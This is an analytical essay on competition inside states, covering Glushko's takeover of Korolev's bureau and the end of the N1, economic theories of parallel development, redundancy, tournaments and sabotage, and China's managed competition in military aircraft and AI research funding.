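Glushko proposed replacing the N1 with a family of rockets that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene, the combination he had refused to use for Korolev. Ustinov came to the bureau on August 13, 1974, to hear the plan. Boris Komissarov, the VPK's deputy chairman, asked Glushko why he was now offering engines he had flatly rejected while Korolev was alive.

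Glushko answered that he had never opposed such engines in principle. He said that in the early 1960s nobody had enough experience to build very powerful ones by the government's deadline, and that trying would have been a gamble. He was now confident he could achieve stable combustion by giving each engine four chambers instead of a single very large one.

This explanation has some merit, since Kuznetsov had needed about ten years to make his oxygen engines reliable. But in 1962 Glushko had also objected to oxygen on grounds of cost and safety. His job had changed too. As head of the main space bureau, he no longer worked mostly for the military. He needed to lift heavy payloads, and he would control the whole rocket.

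Glushko had come to favor oxygen, but he called Kuznetsov's oxygen engines "rotten" in a conversation with Chertok. By then Kuznetsov had put a much better version into production. His team had made 220 test firings with 76 of the improved engines and had run one of them ten times without an overhaul. Glushko had no equivalent engines yet. He could have started with Kuznetsov's if he had only wanted a good oxygen engine, so the old rivalry very likely played a part in his decision.

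He criticized the N1's design more strongly. He said that, relative to volume, its first stage weighed two and a half times as much as the Saturn V's, and its second stage five times as much. His own rockets would use identical blocks small enough to leave the factory in one piece. Engineers could fire each block on the ground and then fly one on a small rocket before combining several into a large one. This would have avoided the N1's problem of an untested first stage.

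The rest of his plan was as unrealistic as anything the rival bureaus had promised in the 1960s. He wanted 12 billion rubles and offered a Moon expedition in 1981 and flights to Mars in 1983. Vladimir Barmin, who designed the launch sites, said the true cost would be twice as high and crossed out the new rockets on the chalkboard.

### Did the merger end the rivalry?

The merger ended the quarrel over engines that had begun with Korolev and Glushko, but only by putting Glushko's side in charge of Korolev's. Ustinov's group had already turned against the N1, and there were good reasons to stop building a moon rocket that the government no longer had much use for. But Glushko was a poor choice to judge whether Kuznetsov's engines and the finished rockets were worth keeping.

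At the August meeting Barmin noticed the N1's developers sitting in silence and guessed that Glushko had forbidden them to defend it. Chertok had told his own staff that the N1 would probably fly after one or two more launches, but he spent most of his speech on computers and the reliability of electronics. The frankest criticism came from Barmin, the guidance designer Nikolai Pilyugin and government officials, none of whom worked for Glushko. Before the merger, Korolev's bureau could have argued with Glushko as an equal.

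The leadership could still overrule Glushko. Ustinov told him not to abandon the Soyuz spacecraft or the bureau's space stations, which were already successful. Glushko warned that building a Soviet answer to the American Space Shuttle would take so many people and resources that his lunar plans would become unrealistic. Keldysh replied that the shuttle might give the United States a decisive military advantage. The government went ahead with a Soviet version, and Glushko's lunar base was never built.

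The rivalry with Chelomei continued because the merger left out his bureau. He was building a space station called Almaz while Energia built its own. Ivan Serbin, who supervised the defense industry for the party, complained at the August meeting that the two projects were still running side by side and that neither bureau was a private firm. Energia also lost its Kuybyshev branch, which became an independent bureau under Dmitri Kozlov on June 30, 1974.

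Glushko's victory immediately ended the chance to fly the rebuilt N1. Before the fourth launch in 1972, Afanasyev had warned Chertok that another failure might end the program, and Chertok later wondered whether they should have waited for the new engines. Nobody knows whether the fifth rocket would have worked, but testing it would have been fairly cheap because it was already built, and one more flight would have shown whether Kuznetsov's improvements were enough.

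Chertok told his staff in 1974 that starting again with new rockets would delay a Soviet moon landing until at least 1982 and cost another five or six billion rubles. Glushko's large rocket, Energia, flew successfully twice in the late 1980s, but the program ended for lack of money after the Soviet Union collapsed. A smaller version of its oxygen engine later powered the American Atlas III and Atlas V. The Atlas V competed for customers with Proton, which used older Glushko engines.

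## What scholars concluded about competition inside the state, 1961–2004

In 1974, Ustinov merged Glushko's design bureau with Korolev's old one and put Glushko in charge. American scholars had by then been arguing for more than a decade that such mergers could be a mistake. Most of them were responding to reformers who saw any overlap between government bodies as waste.

### What civilians gain when services quarrel

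Between the world wars the US Army clashed with educators, unions and churches over officer training in colleges, while the Navy and the shipbuilders fought almost alone against disarmament. After 1945 each service's main opponent was usually another service. Huntington thought this made the armed forces easier to govern, because a service busy fighting a rival had less energy for fighting civilians, and civilians who heard competing advice learned more and had a real choice.

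The B-36 dispute fits this argument only in part. The admirals' first target was the Air Force, but they also fought Johnson once he had cancelled their carrier. Civilian leaders could avoid conflict with the services through interservice rivalry only until they had to choose between them.

Competition also lets leaders judge an organization's work against a rival's. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood 2026) applies the economist Gordon Tullock's ideas about why bureaucracies fail to carry out orders. If each level of a ten-level organization obeys 90 percent of its orders, only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes are carried out at the bottom. No leader can inspect enough work to correct this, but a leader can compare two organizations that do the same job. In the Second World War, President Roosevelt noticed how little staff work lay behind his own chiefs' plans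 only after he saw the plans of their British counterparts.

Competition can also make a service follow orders it would otherwise neglect. After World War II, the Air Force was told to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it planned attacks deep inside the Soviet Union instead. It complied in 1951 because neglecting the task would have given the Army and Navy an opportunity to develop tactical nuclear weapons. Rivalry had a similar effect on air support for ground troops, which the Army had left to the Air Force in return for a promise of reliable help. When the Air Force neglected that promise, the Army developed attack helicopters, and the Air Force responded with the A-10, a plane built to support ground troops.

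Wood is less convincing in claiming that the Navy hurried Polaris because of the Air Force's success with the Minuteman missile. Polaris went to sea in 1960, about two years before the first Minutemen were ready.

These benefits last only while the services compete, and the services may prefer a truce. In 1986 Congress strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and pushed the services to plan together. They opposed the law at first, but according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Sapolsky's 1996 article, they came to champion cooperation because it kept civilians from playing them off against each other. A defense secretary finds it hard to overrule generals and admirals who all give the same advice. Sapolsky expected tight budgets to end such truces, and Truman's budget ceiling of 1949 had set the services against each other.

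Wood worries that if services are allowed to take on each other's missions, but civilians never move money from the worse performer to the better one, the country will just pay for more of everything. This happened when Brezhnev bought both Yangel's and Chelomei's missiles.

### What a second team is worth

Nelson made a narrower case for competition in a version of his RAND work published in 1961, arguing that parallel development pays when early estimates are poor and early work is cheap.

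If two teams each have a 40 percent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, both will fail 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Hiring the second team therefore raises the chance of success from 60 to 84 percent. If a working weapon is worth $200 million, the extra 24 percentage points are worth $48 million, which is more than the $30 million each team costs. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, give the general rule that a second team is worth hiring when *p*(1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is each team's probability of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost of a team.

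The government can use the same reasoning to decide when to drop a team. Say that after a year of tests the first team's chance of success has risen to 90 percent, and the second team needs another $20 million to finish. The second team matters only in the 10 percent of cases where the first one fails, and it will succeed in 60 percent of those. Keeping it is therefore worth 6 percent of $200 million, or $12 million. Since that is less than $20 million, the government should drop the second team. Kistiakowsky reasoned much like this in early 1958, when he recommended ending Jupiter because both missiles looked likely to work.

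Shared parts reduce the value of the second team. Suppose a component both teams use has a 20 percent chance of failing, and each design has a separate 25 percent chance of failing for other reasons. Each team still fails 40 percent of the time, but both fail 25 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. The second team is then worth $30 million, exactly what it costs. Thor and Jupiter had this problem because they used the same engine.

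In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reworks Nelson's own example, a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests have a 40 percent chance of showing that it is a good design, which the Air Force can finish in another 20 months for another $50 million. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force tests all its prototypes and then finishes one.

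| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes cost less overall than one, because the Air Force is less likely to end up with an expensive design. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best. Scherer added the option in the last row, which Nelson had left out, of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, so the case for parallel teams depends heavily on how much the government would pay to finish sooner.

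Scherer had studied the trade-off between time and cost in a 1962 book with the economist Merton Peck. They listed several ways to save time at extra cost: assigning more talent, backing several approaches, or starting later tests before getting all the information from earlier ones. Overlapping the tests is the most dangerous of these, and Yangel's crew was doing it on the evening the R-16 exploded. Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, rejected the idea of a trade-off and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

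Nelson's arithmetic leaves out politics. In his example, the Air Force drops the losing prototypes as soon as the results are in, and nobody lobbies to save them. The engineers also behave the same way whether or not they have a competitor. In practice, Wilson could not get the services to accept a choice between Thor and Jupiter, and by then both services had far more than a prototype to defend.

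### When a backup makes things worse

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau extended the case for duplication to government in general. He described a flight whose pilot landed safely with a damaged rudder because other features of the aircraft could compensate. Landau thought public agencies, like airliners, needed spare capacity to be reliable. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organization with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Managers who remove every overlap act as if they already know the right answer. The August 1974 meeting, at which the N1's developers sat in silence under their new chief, illustrates Landau's warning.

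Jonathan Bendor followed this up in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book about public transport agencies in American cities, which argued that overlapping agencies can be worth having even when their failures are partly linked. The example with the shared component supports his argument, since a linked second team still cut the chance of total failure from 40 to 25 percent.

A second agency may well affect how hard the first one works, unlike a spare hydraulic pump, which has no effect on how hard the first pump works. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier theorists had treated agencies' behavior as fixed. In Ting's model, agencies choose how much effort to make and may want a different policy from their principal's. A second agency is most useful when the agencies disagree with the principal. Several agencies can do worse than one if each leaves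 the work to the others.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, took up a practical case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

- **Shared failures.** One fault can disable every backup. Each new guard also adds to the chance that one of them is working for the attackers.
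- **Shirking.** People take less care when they expect someone else to do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives examples of the first two. A DC-10 airliner had three sets of hydraulic lines, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident destroyed them all. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem.

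Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which one guard alone is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60 percent effective, and 84 percent effective together. A third guard adds nothing, four guards together are about 76 percent effective, and six are zero percent effective.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that these results depend on numbers Sagan assumed. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, instead of 15 points, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards. With a 5 percent reduction, it gets close to 100 percent. Bunn added that a larger force could require guards to work in pairs, which makes betrayal harder, and might be more willing to stand and fight. Bunn recommended using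 mock attacks to test how well guard forces of different sizes perform.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasoning with a computer simulation. In the simulation, shared failures made security worse as the force grew, and shirking added to the harm. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to a shared failure. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation largely from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are consistent with one another but provides little evidence of how strong the effects are in practice.

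A guard gains nothing when a colleague misses an intruder, but a weapons laboratory can gain from a rival's mistake, as Livermore could by finding a fault in a Los Alamos warhead. Rivals are also less likely to leave the work to each other, because a team that does so may lose the contract, but competing for the contract may also make them want each other to fail.

### Prizes for coming first

In economics, a tournament is a contest in which pay depends on rank. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen worked out the basic theory in 1981. A tournament suits a principal who can't judge how good a piece of work is but can tell which of two is better. It also cancels out luck that affects both sides equally, such as a steel shortage.

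Blanken and Lepore recommend such contests for government agencies whose work officials can't evaluate, and use Livermore as an example. Political leaders may not have known enough physics to assess Los Alamos's doubts about a small one-megaton warhead, but they could see that Livermore's warhead worked in its 1962 trial. The trial missed the corrosion in other warheads, which is a problem for the example because a contest rewards what the judges can see.

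Lazear showed in 1989 that tournaments have another drawback, which is that they reward a team for setting its rival back. Suppose the winner gets $100 million more than the loser, and each extra unit of effort raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. That unit is worth $1 million to the team, so it will work harder until another unit would cost it more than $1 million. But because only the gap between the teams decides who wins, setting the rival back by one unit also raises the team's chance by one point, and so is also worth $1 million.

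Let *D* be the difference between the prizes and *g* the increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of lead. Each team adds effort until the cost of another unit equals *gD*, and does the same with sabotage. A larger *D* therefore produces more of both, and the sabotage harms the principal. Lazear proposed narrowing the gap between winners and losers and accepting somewhat less effort.

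Sabotage in this sense includes refusing to help. The Navy's unsigned attack on the B-36 was a more obvious example, but Glushko did the N1 more harm than any anonymous pamphlet could have when he didn't answer Kuznetsov's request for help.

The gap between what winners and losers received also varied a great deal. Chelomei and Myasishchev each lost a whole bureau to a rival, while Livermore grew despite tests that fizzled. The Soviet designers fought much harder and dirtier than the American laboratories, as Lazear's theory predicts, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that this only weakly supports the theory.

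The theory applies best to rivals who are closely matched. When one team is far ahead, a little more effort is unlikely to change the result, and both teams may ease off. This is another reason to doubt that competition from Korolev's R-9, which was far behind, caused the haste at Tyuratam in October 1960.

### Safety that nobody measures

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how rewarding speed can reduce safety even though nobody wants that. In their model, an employee or team divides its time among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure much better than others.

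Suppose the state values each month saved at $5 million and pays a team that much for it. A month of testing would prevent failures costing $10 million, so the state would be better off with the test. But if officials can't tell a thorough test from a poor one, they can't pay for thoroughness. The team then earns $5 million more by skipping the test, and a larger bonus for speed would give it even more reason to do so.

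Holmström and Milgrom proposed two remedies. The principal can weaken the reward for the task it measures, or even pay a fixed salary. It can also assign the hard-to-measure task to different people, whose pay does not depend on speed. The first remedy works only if people will do some careful work without extra pay. Many engineers will, but relying on this is uncomfortable in a warhead program.

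Norman describes the same problem among individual workers. They see finishing the job on time as certain and an accident as only possible, so the most dedicated prop open locked doors and write down passwords. Korolev similarly gave up the N1's test stand because its cost was certain, while the crashes it might have prevented were still hypothetical.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies even without a rival, since a single team with a deadline and a bonus will skip the same test. If the principal is the one in a hurry, merging the competitors does not solve the problem, as the Soviet bomb project had already shown.

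### When rivalry helps

These theories imply that competition is most useful early in a program, when a second design costs little and differs enough from the first to fail for different reasons. The principal needs a date for choosing and a judge who understands the work but doesn't belong to either team. Losing the contract should not end the careers of the people on the losing team. Someone who gains nothing from finishing early should decide when testing is complete.

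None of the programs from the atomic bomb to the N1 rocket met all of these conditions. The Keldysh commission was a competent judge, but the government could not make Glushko help the winner. Groves never had to eliminate a competitor, but he built full-sized plants before he knew which would work, and few governments would spend that much outside a world war.

Competition is most harmful when being first brings a large reward, officials cannot judge safety, and rivals depend on each other for engines or test stands. The Soviet N1 program met most of these conditions. The state also kept funding the losing bureaus, which gave them reason to keep trying.

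Cote's comparison of Polaris with Trident II partly supports the claim that rivalry produces new ideas. Kilduff, To and colleagues, in *We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, suggest that managers use rivalry to encourage risk-taking where experiments are valuable. More risk-taking would be undesirable among people deciding whether to drain a leaking missile.

The economist William Niskanen predicted that merging competing bureaus into a single monopoly would raise their total budget. According to Wood, Niskanen's strongest confirmation, in a 1975 article, was the merger of the Army and Navy under the Department of Defense. Niskanen controlled for influences such as output, but the merger coincided with the start of the Cold War, which would have raised military spending however the services were organized.

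## China's managed competition in aircraft and AI, 1999–2026

China's government has repeatedly changed the number of its weapons companies, adding rivals for competition or merging companies for size, whereas Niskanen had in mind a government that merges its bureaus once. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Rapidly Growing Chinese Defense Industry*, the government divided the industry into five sectors with two state-owned groups in each. It added an eleventh group, for electronics, in 2002, merged the two aviation groups in 2008 and folded one nuclear company into another in 2018.

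China had copied its defense industry from the Soviet Union, but it tried to design competition for the whole industry at once, whereas Khrushchev had created rivals to Korolev one bureau at a time.

### One aviation company becomes two

At the end of the 1990s China's aircraft industry was losing money and could not build what the armed forces wanted as tension grew over Taiwan. In July 1999 the government split the state company, Aviation Industries of China (AVIC), into AVIC I and AVIC II. AVIC's president, Zhu Yuli, had told the press that the two groups "will compete and co-operate", according to the aviation trade publication FlightGlobal. A state commission took over AVIC's administrative functions and was supposed to stay out of the new companies' regular business.

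The split created few real competitors because the two companies mostly made different things. AVIC I, with 281,000 employees, took most of the combat aircraft, and AVIC II, with 220,000, took helicopters and light aircraft. FlightGlobal noted some overlap in engines, airborne systems, trainers and military aircraft. But the country's two main fighter makers, in Chengdu and Shenyang, both went to AVIC I. The air force therefore still had to buy new fighters from one company, and the industry's strongest rivals still reported to the same managers.

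Some of those managers were skeptical from the start. Tang Xiaoping, who ran marketing at AVIC I, told the journalist Andrzej Jeziorski that he was not convinced the split would produce competition. More than a year later, FlightGlobal found little evidence of progress.

The industry returned to profit in 2003, and its revenue and earnings then grew every year. The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung credited a set of reforms from the late 1990s in *Remaking Cinderella* (2010), his testimony to a US congressional commission. The government gave the armed forces, especially the air force, the leading role in deciding what to develop. It moved research money from failing projects to promising ones, and new managers laid off tens of thousands of workers. These changes came at about the same time as the split, and military orders were also growing, so the recovery is not proof that competition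 between AVIC I and AVIC II helped.

Later judgments of the split are mostly negative. In *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, Cheung (2019) calls the division of the defense monopolies "largely a failure" and blames poor institutional design. A foreign executive quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Fusing Chinese Commercial and Military Aviation Industries* saw no significant economic benefit, because the government had not let foreign companies compete.

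### The halves rejoin

In 2008 the government approved a merger of AVIC I and AVIC II and named the new company AVIC again. Yuen Liben, an adviser to AVIC I, told reporters that the two firms should never have been separated and that the split had dispersed their resources, according to the South China Morning Post. AVIC I's general manager led the group preparing the merger, FlightGlobal reported, so Yuen was hardly neutral. The Soviet government had also put one side in charge when it merged Korolev's old bureau with Glushko's in 1974.

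Cheung says the two companies merged partly because they were too small to compete abroad with Boeing and other Western manufacturers. In 2009 the reunited AVIC had revenue of $28 billion. It also had its best year yet for foreign military sales, mostly because Pakistan bought 42 JF-17 fighters for $1 billion.

The government was also dividing the industry by product. Perrett's *Avic Advances But Struggles To Maintain Focus* describes a plan to group AVIC's factories into specialized subsidiaries, such as Avicopter for helicopters. That same year the government set up a separate company, Comac, for airliners, and in 2016 it moved AVIC's engine makers into their own company. These changes gave neglected products their own managers without creating a second supplier for any of them.

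Putting the factories and institutes under one owner also did not make them cooperate. In 2010, two years after the merger, Cheung counted more than 130 large and medium-sized aviation factories and research institutes, many of which could do the same work. He blamed their lack of coordination on "intense rivalry, local protectionism, and huge geographical distances". The duplication dated from Mao's time, when the government scattered plants across the interior. A national company may want to close one of two similar plants, but the city that would lose the jobs has reason to resist.

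### Chengdu and Shenyang

Chengdu and Shenyang each have a fighter design institute and a factory. Before China developed stealth aircraft, Chengdu mainly built the J-7, a small fighter descended from a Soviet design, and the newer J-10. Shenyang built the J-8II and then the J-11, a version of the Russian Su-27. It assembled nearly 100 J-11s under license between 1998 and 2005, then copied the Su-27 without permission as the J-11B, which angered Moscow.

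In the late 2000s the air force considered stealth fighter designs from both institutes and chose Chengdu's, for reasons that are still largely secret. That design became the J-20, which first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. Eight months before that flight, Cheung had told the US commission that China would probably not manage a true stealth fighter within a decade. Since a specialist misjudged the state of the technology so badly, outside accounts of why the air force chose one design over the other deserve even less confidence.

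Shenyang lost the order but kept working on stealth. Its smaller FC-31 flew in October 2012, and Shenyang sought foreign customers for it because the Chinese air force had not ordered it. The navy later adopted a carrier version, the J-35, which flew in 2021. A land-based version for the air force, the J-35A, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and in 2025 the navy showed J-35s taking off from its newest carrier.

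Like the J-35, the US Army's Jupiter missile survived a lost contest, but it nearly duplicated Thor. The J-35 is easier to defend as policy because it gave China a stealth fighter for carriers, a role the heavier J-20 did not fill. But it is less clear that anyone planned it that way in 2012, when Shenyang had an aircraft and no Chinese buyer.

The armed forces' structure helped Shenyang, because the navy may still be interested in a design that fails to win over the air force. In late 2015 the leadership created an Equipment Development Department to manage weapons centrally. Its predecessor had favored the ground forces. Cheung thought the new department's success in making the services cooperate would depend on its relations with their own armament departments, which the reform had left in place.

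Defense research institutes are also hard to close. The law treats them as public institutions, so their parent companies could not easily restructure them or sell shares. Some are very profitable. One shipbuilding group reportedly earned 30 percent of its 2014 profits from its 28 institutes. In 2016 officials began drafting rules to let some institutes become ordinary companies. The US Air Force's Air University (2024) still listed Chengdu's institute as a separate unit in its directory of AVIC.

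On December 26, 2024, new combat aircraft from both institutes flew in public view. Chengdu's was large and had three engines, while Shenyang's was smaller and had two. Neither had a tail fin. Foreign observers call them the J-36 and the J-50, but the government has not announced names. Both continued test flights in 2025, and that autumn a second Chengdu prototype appeared with redesigned exhausts and landing gear.

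The shared date suggests coordination, since it was Mao Zedong's birthday and the authorities could easily have kept either aircraft out of sight. If the air force wants a large aircraft for long range and a smaller one to fly in greater numbers, the two programs complement each other. If it plans to buy only one, it is running a parallel development program of the kind Nelson recommended, though with expensive, full-sized aircraft. Outsiders don't know which is true, or whether the air force has set a date for choosing.

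Having two fighter designers only partly protected China against setbacks. In 2010, Chengdu's J-10 and Shenyang's J-11 both still depended on engines imported from Russia, so an interruption in supply would have hurt both.

The timetables show little sign of reckless haste. The J-20 took more than six years to get from first flight to service, and nine years passed between the first flights of the FC-31 and the J-35. China says little about problems in its military aircraft programs, so a serious accident or a skipped test might not have become public. But on the available evidence, Shenyang responded to losing by waiting for another customer.

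### A national AI team with assigned positions

In AI, the government began by assigning companies separate fields. On November 15, 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology named four private companies to each build an "open innovation platform", according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. The ministry added a fifth, SenseTime, in 2018. The press called them the "national team".

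| Company | Assigned field | First general-purpose chatbot or model |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | March 2023 |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | April 2023 |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | September 2023 |
| iFlytek | Speech | May 2023 |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | April 2023 |

DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes the national team title as an exchange between a company and the state. The company got official backing and access to something the state controlled, such as roads for testing Baidu's cars, medical data for Tencent and the courts for iFlytek. In return it was supposed to share data and software with smaller firms, help set technical standards and report to the government every year. It was to lead other firms in its assigned field, but it had no monopoly there, and no rule kept it out of other fields.

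By August 2019 the team had 15 members, including Huawei, and other companies could still apply. Applicants now proposed their own fields, and a panel of experts assessed them. This made overlap more likely, and DigiChina noted that many members were already competing in one another's fields. It also thought leading companies would probably have built such platforms without a government plan.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also planned to choose up to three companies in each of 17 priority areas, for as many as 51 places, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'*. The science ministry's list had one leader for each field, so the government had apparently not settled on how much competition it wanted.

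### What language models did to the assigned fields

The assigned fields made sense when each AI system did one kind of work. A program that read eye scans could not do legal work for a court, so Tencent could lead in medical imaging without competing with iFlytek. But a large language model trained on large and varied text can draft a legal document, answer a patient's question or write software, so a company that trains a good one has a product for almost every field on the list.

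OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within ten months, all five original members of the national team had released general-purpose models, and the government made no visible effort to hold them to their fields. From August 2023 it instead required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering such a service to the public. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services. Officials could thus keep any model off the Chinese market, and they used this power mostly to control the content the models generated.

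DeepSeek, a company outside the team, then took the lead. It was founded in 2023 with money from a Chinese hedge fund, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. Moonshot AI, another newcomer not on the original list, also became a serious competitor.

The national team did achieve some of its aims. Its members got access to hospitals, courts and city streets, which DeepSeek did not need to train a language model. But the list did not determine who would lead in AI. A company without state backing has no buyer for a fighter, whereas DeepSeek could use private money to hire engineers, buy chips and find users.

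In its 2020 call for AI research projects, China's science ministry offered to fund up to four projects on natural-language understanding and wanted a general language model as one of the results. Each project could include no more than two institutions. This was a sensible way to spread risk in basic research, but the projects were too small to produce a model like R1.

### Open bidding and horse racing

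Chinese ministries also use competition to award research money. In open bidding, or *jiebang guashuai* (roughly, "taking down a posted challenge and taking command"), officials publish a list of technical problems with measurable targets, and almost any team may offer to solve one. According to *Unveiling the list and assuming control*, by the research firm China Policy, teams define milestones and sign pledges known as "military oaths", and actual users then judge the results.

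Xi Jinping, China's leader, proposed using open competitions to award research funding in 2016. In 2021, the science ministry awarded about 2 billion yuan this way, about 11 percent of the total under its main research program.

In "horse racing" (*saima zhi*), officials fund several teams to solve the same problem, compare their results and stop supporting the weaker ones. Like other parallel development, this lets officials see some results before they choose. The teams keep competing during the work, whereas in open bidding most of the competition takes place before the work starts.

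China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out a careful version of managed competition in its *2020 Application Guide for New Generation AI Projects*. It would normally fund one project per task. If the two best proposals had similar scores and clearly different technical approaches, it would fund both for a first stage, then evaluate them and decide how to continue. Wilson had set no such decision point when he approved both Thor and Jupiter. Requiring different approaches also made it less likely that both projects would fail for the same reason.

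The New Generation AI Major Project Office's *First Public Call for Projects, 2026* uses horse racing for one of its six tasks and ordinary open competition for the other five. In the horse-racing task, three teams are to build tools that find and repair hallucinations in scientific work. These are errors that language models sometimes make, such as inventing facts or citing papers that don't exist. The tools must detect at least 90 percent of false citations and reduce the rate of hallucinations by at least 15 percent without making the model worse at other things.

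In this call, officials have tried to measure care, the kind of work that Holmström and Milgrom feared would go unrewarded, so a team can't win just by finishing first. A team could still tune its tool to the official tests and miss other errors. Unlike the 2020 call, this one neither requires the three teams to use different methods nor sets a date for dropping any of them. The projects last two years.

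There is little evidence yet on how well either method works. Guo, Yan and Huo, of the science ministry's own evaluation center, write in *A Life-Cycle Evaluation System for "Horse Racing" Projects* (2024) that horse racing is still at an early stage and that even its meaning and proper uses remain unclear. The state newspaper China Daily reported that pilot programs for open bidding had varying degrees of success. An official told reporters that open bidding had encouraged many institutions and companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and at one point seven Chinese vaccines were in the last phase of trials. But the pandemic would have been a strong incentive under any funding rule. Xue, Zhang and colleagues find in *Breaking Barriers, Facing Challenges* that open bidding gives young researchers more opportunities but still has trouble balancing efficiency and fairness.

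### Who can end a contest, and what the losers keep

On paper, officials have clear powers to stop these projects. The *Interim Measures for the National Key R&D Program* (2024), issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Ministry of Finance, let the ministries in charge use both methods. An agency that wants to end a whole program must ask the science and finance ministries to review the request before it goes up for approval.

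China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has rules for individual projects in its part of the program, the *Detailed Rules for Managing Key Special Projects*. Anyone who signed a project's contract may propose ending the project, for example because the technical approach has proved unworkable or the money has not arrived. A management agency studies the proposal, and the ministry's leaders decide. A late project can normally get only one extension, of no more than a year.

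The penalties for failure are moderate. When a project fails its final evaluation, the ministry takes back any unspent central money and sends the institution a warning letter. The project's leader cannot apply for the ministry's programs for three years. But the institution stays open and its other work can continue. A Chinese professor whose grant is at risk therefore has much less reason to use underhanded tactics than Chelomei or Myasishchev had.

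These powers cover only the state's share of the money, which is often small. The science ministry budgeted 870 million yuan of central funds for AI projects in its 2018 application guide, 560 million in 2020 and 472 million in 2022. It also required many applicants to bring other money. For each yuan of central funds, the minimum was one yuan for some tasks in 2018 and two for most applied work in 2020. In the 2026 call, it is four for every task.

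Suppose each of the three teams in the 2026 race receives 10 million yuan from the central government. Each must find at least 40 million elsewhere, so the race costs at least 150 million yuan, of which the central government pays 30 million. If officials drop two teams halfway through, they save about 10 million yuan. The companies or local governments behind those teams can keep paying if they think the work has value. Shenyang was in a similar position with the FC-31, since no one had to stop building the aircraft when the air force refused to order it.

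Matching money helps the state because a company that must pay four fifths of the cost is unlikely to propose a project it does not believe in. But the more outside money officials ask for, the less able they are to stop a project by withdrawing their own.

The state has stronger tools for disciplining private companies. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, nearly forty times the central AI budget in the 2022 call. It could presumably order an AI company to stop training a model. It has not publicly used such an order to reduce the number of competitors, so it is hard to know how well one would work.

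### Too many entrants

In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct research. Naughton et al. (2023) see it as part of Xi's move toward central direction after several years of experiments from below. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, says the system has almost returned to its Cold War origins (IGCC 2025). If central authority were enough to prevent duplication, the new commission should have visibly reduced it.

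It had not done so in AI by July 2025, when Xi asked at a party conference whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. By then officials were campaigning against what they called "involution", competition so intense that companies cut prices and expand until none of them makes a profit. The next month the national planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI and told provinces to build on their own strengths.

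Provinces were copying one another for much the same reason that aircraft plants had survived the merger of 2008. A local official benefits from a new data center or AI company at home, while the cost of having too many is spread across the country. The central government added to the incentive by treating AI as a national priority. In January 2025 it helped set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, more than a hundred times the science ministry's budget for its 2022 call. The fund buys stakes over several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference gives an idea of how much state money an ambitious company might hope for.

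Open bidding now also covers computing power. In the *2025 Open-Bidding Guide for AI Innovation Tasks*, officials asked for a Chinese chip for training large models that by 2027 would run a common type of calculation at least 90 percent as fast as advanced foreign chips. Other tasks concerned clusters for running models and more efficient data centers. American export controls make such chips urgent, so it may be worth paying for several competing designs even while Beijing complains about duplicated data centers.

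Some of this rivalry is clearly planned. The science ministry set rules in advance for when it would fund two AI projects for the same task, and officials knowingly funded three teams to work on hallucinations. The air force has let two institutes develop new aircraft even though their shared owner could have merged them, so it probably wants to keep both.

The duplicated factories and data centers are better evidence that the state can't always suppress competition. Beijing has complained about them for years without getting rid of them, and local governments have protected their own projects. The AI companies' general-purpose models are weaker evidence. The companies ignored the fields that the science ministry had assigned them, but the ministry never made those fields exclusive and may have been happy to see them catch up with OpenAI.

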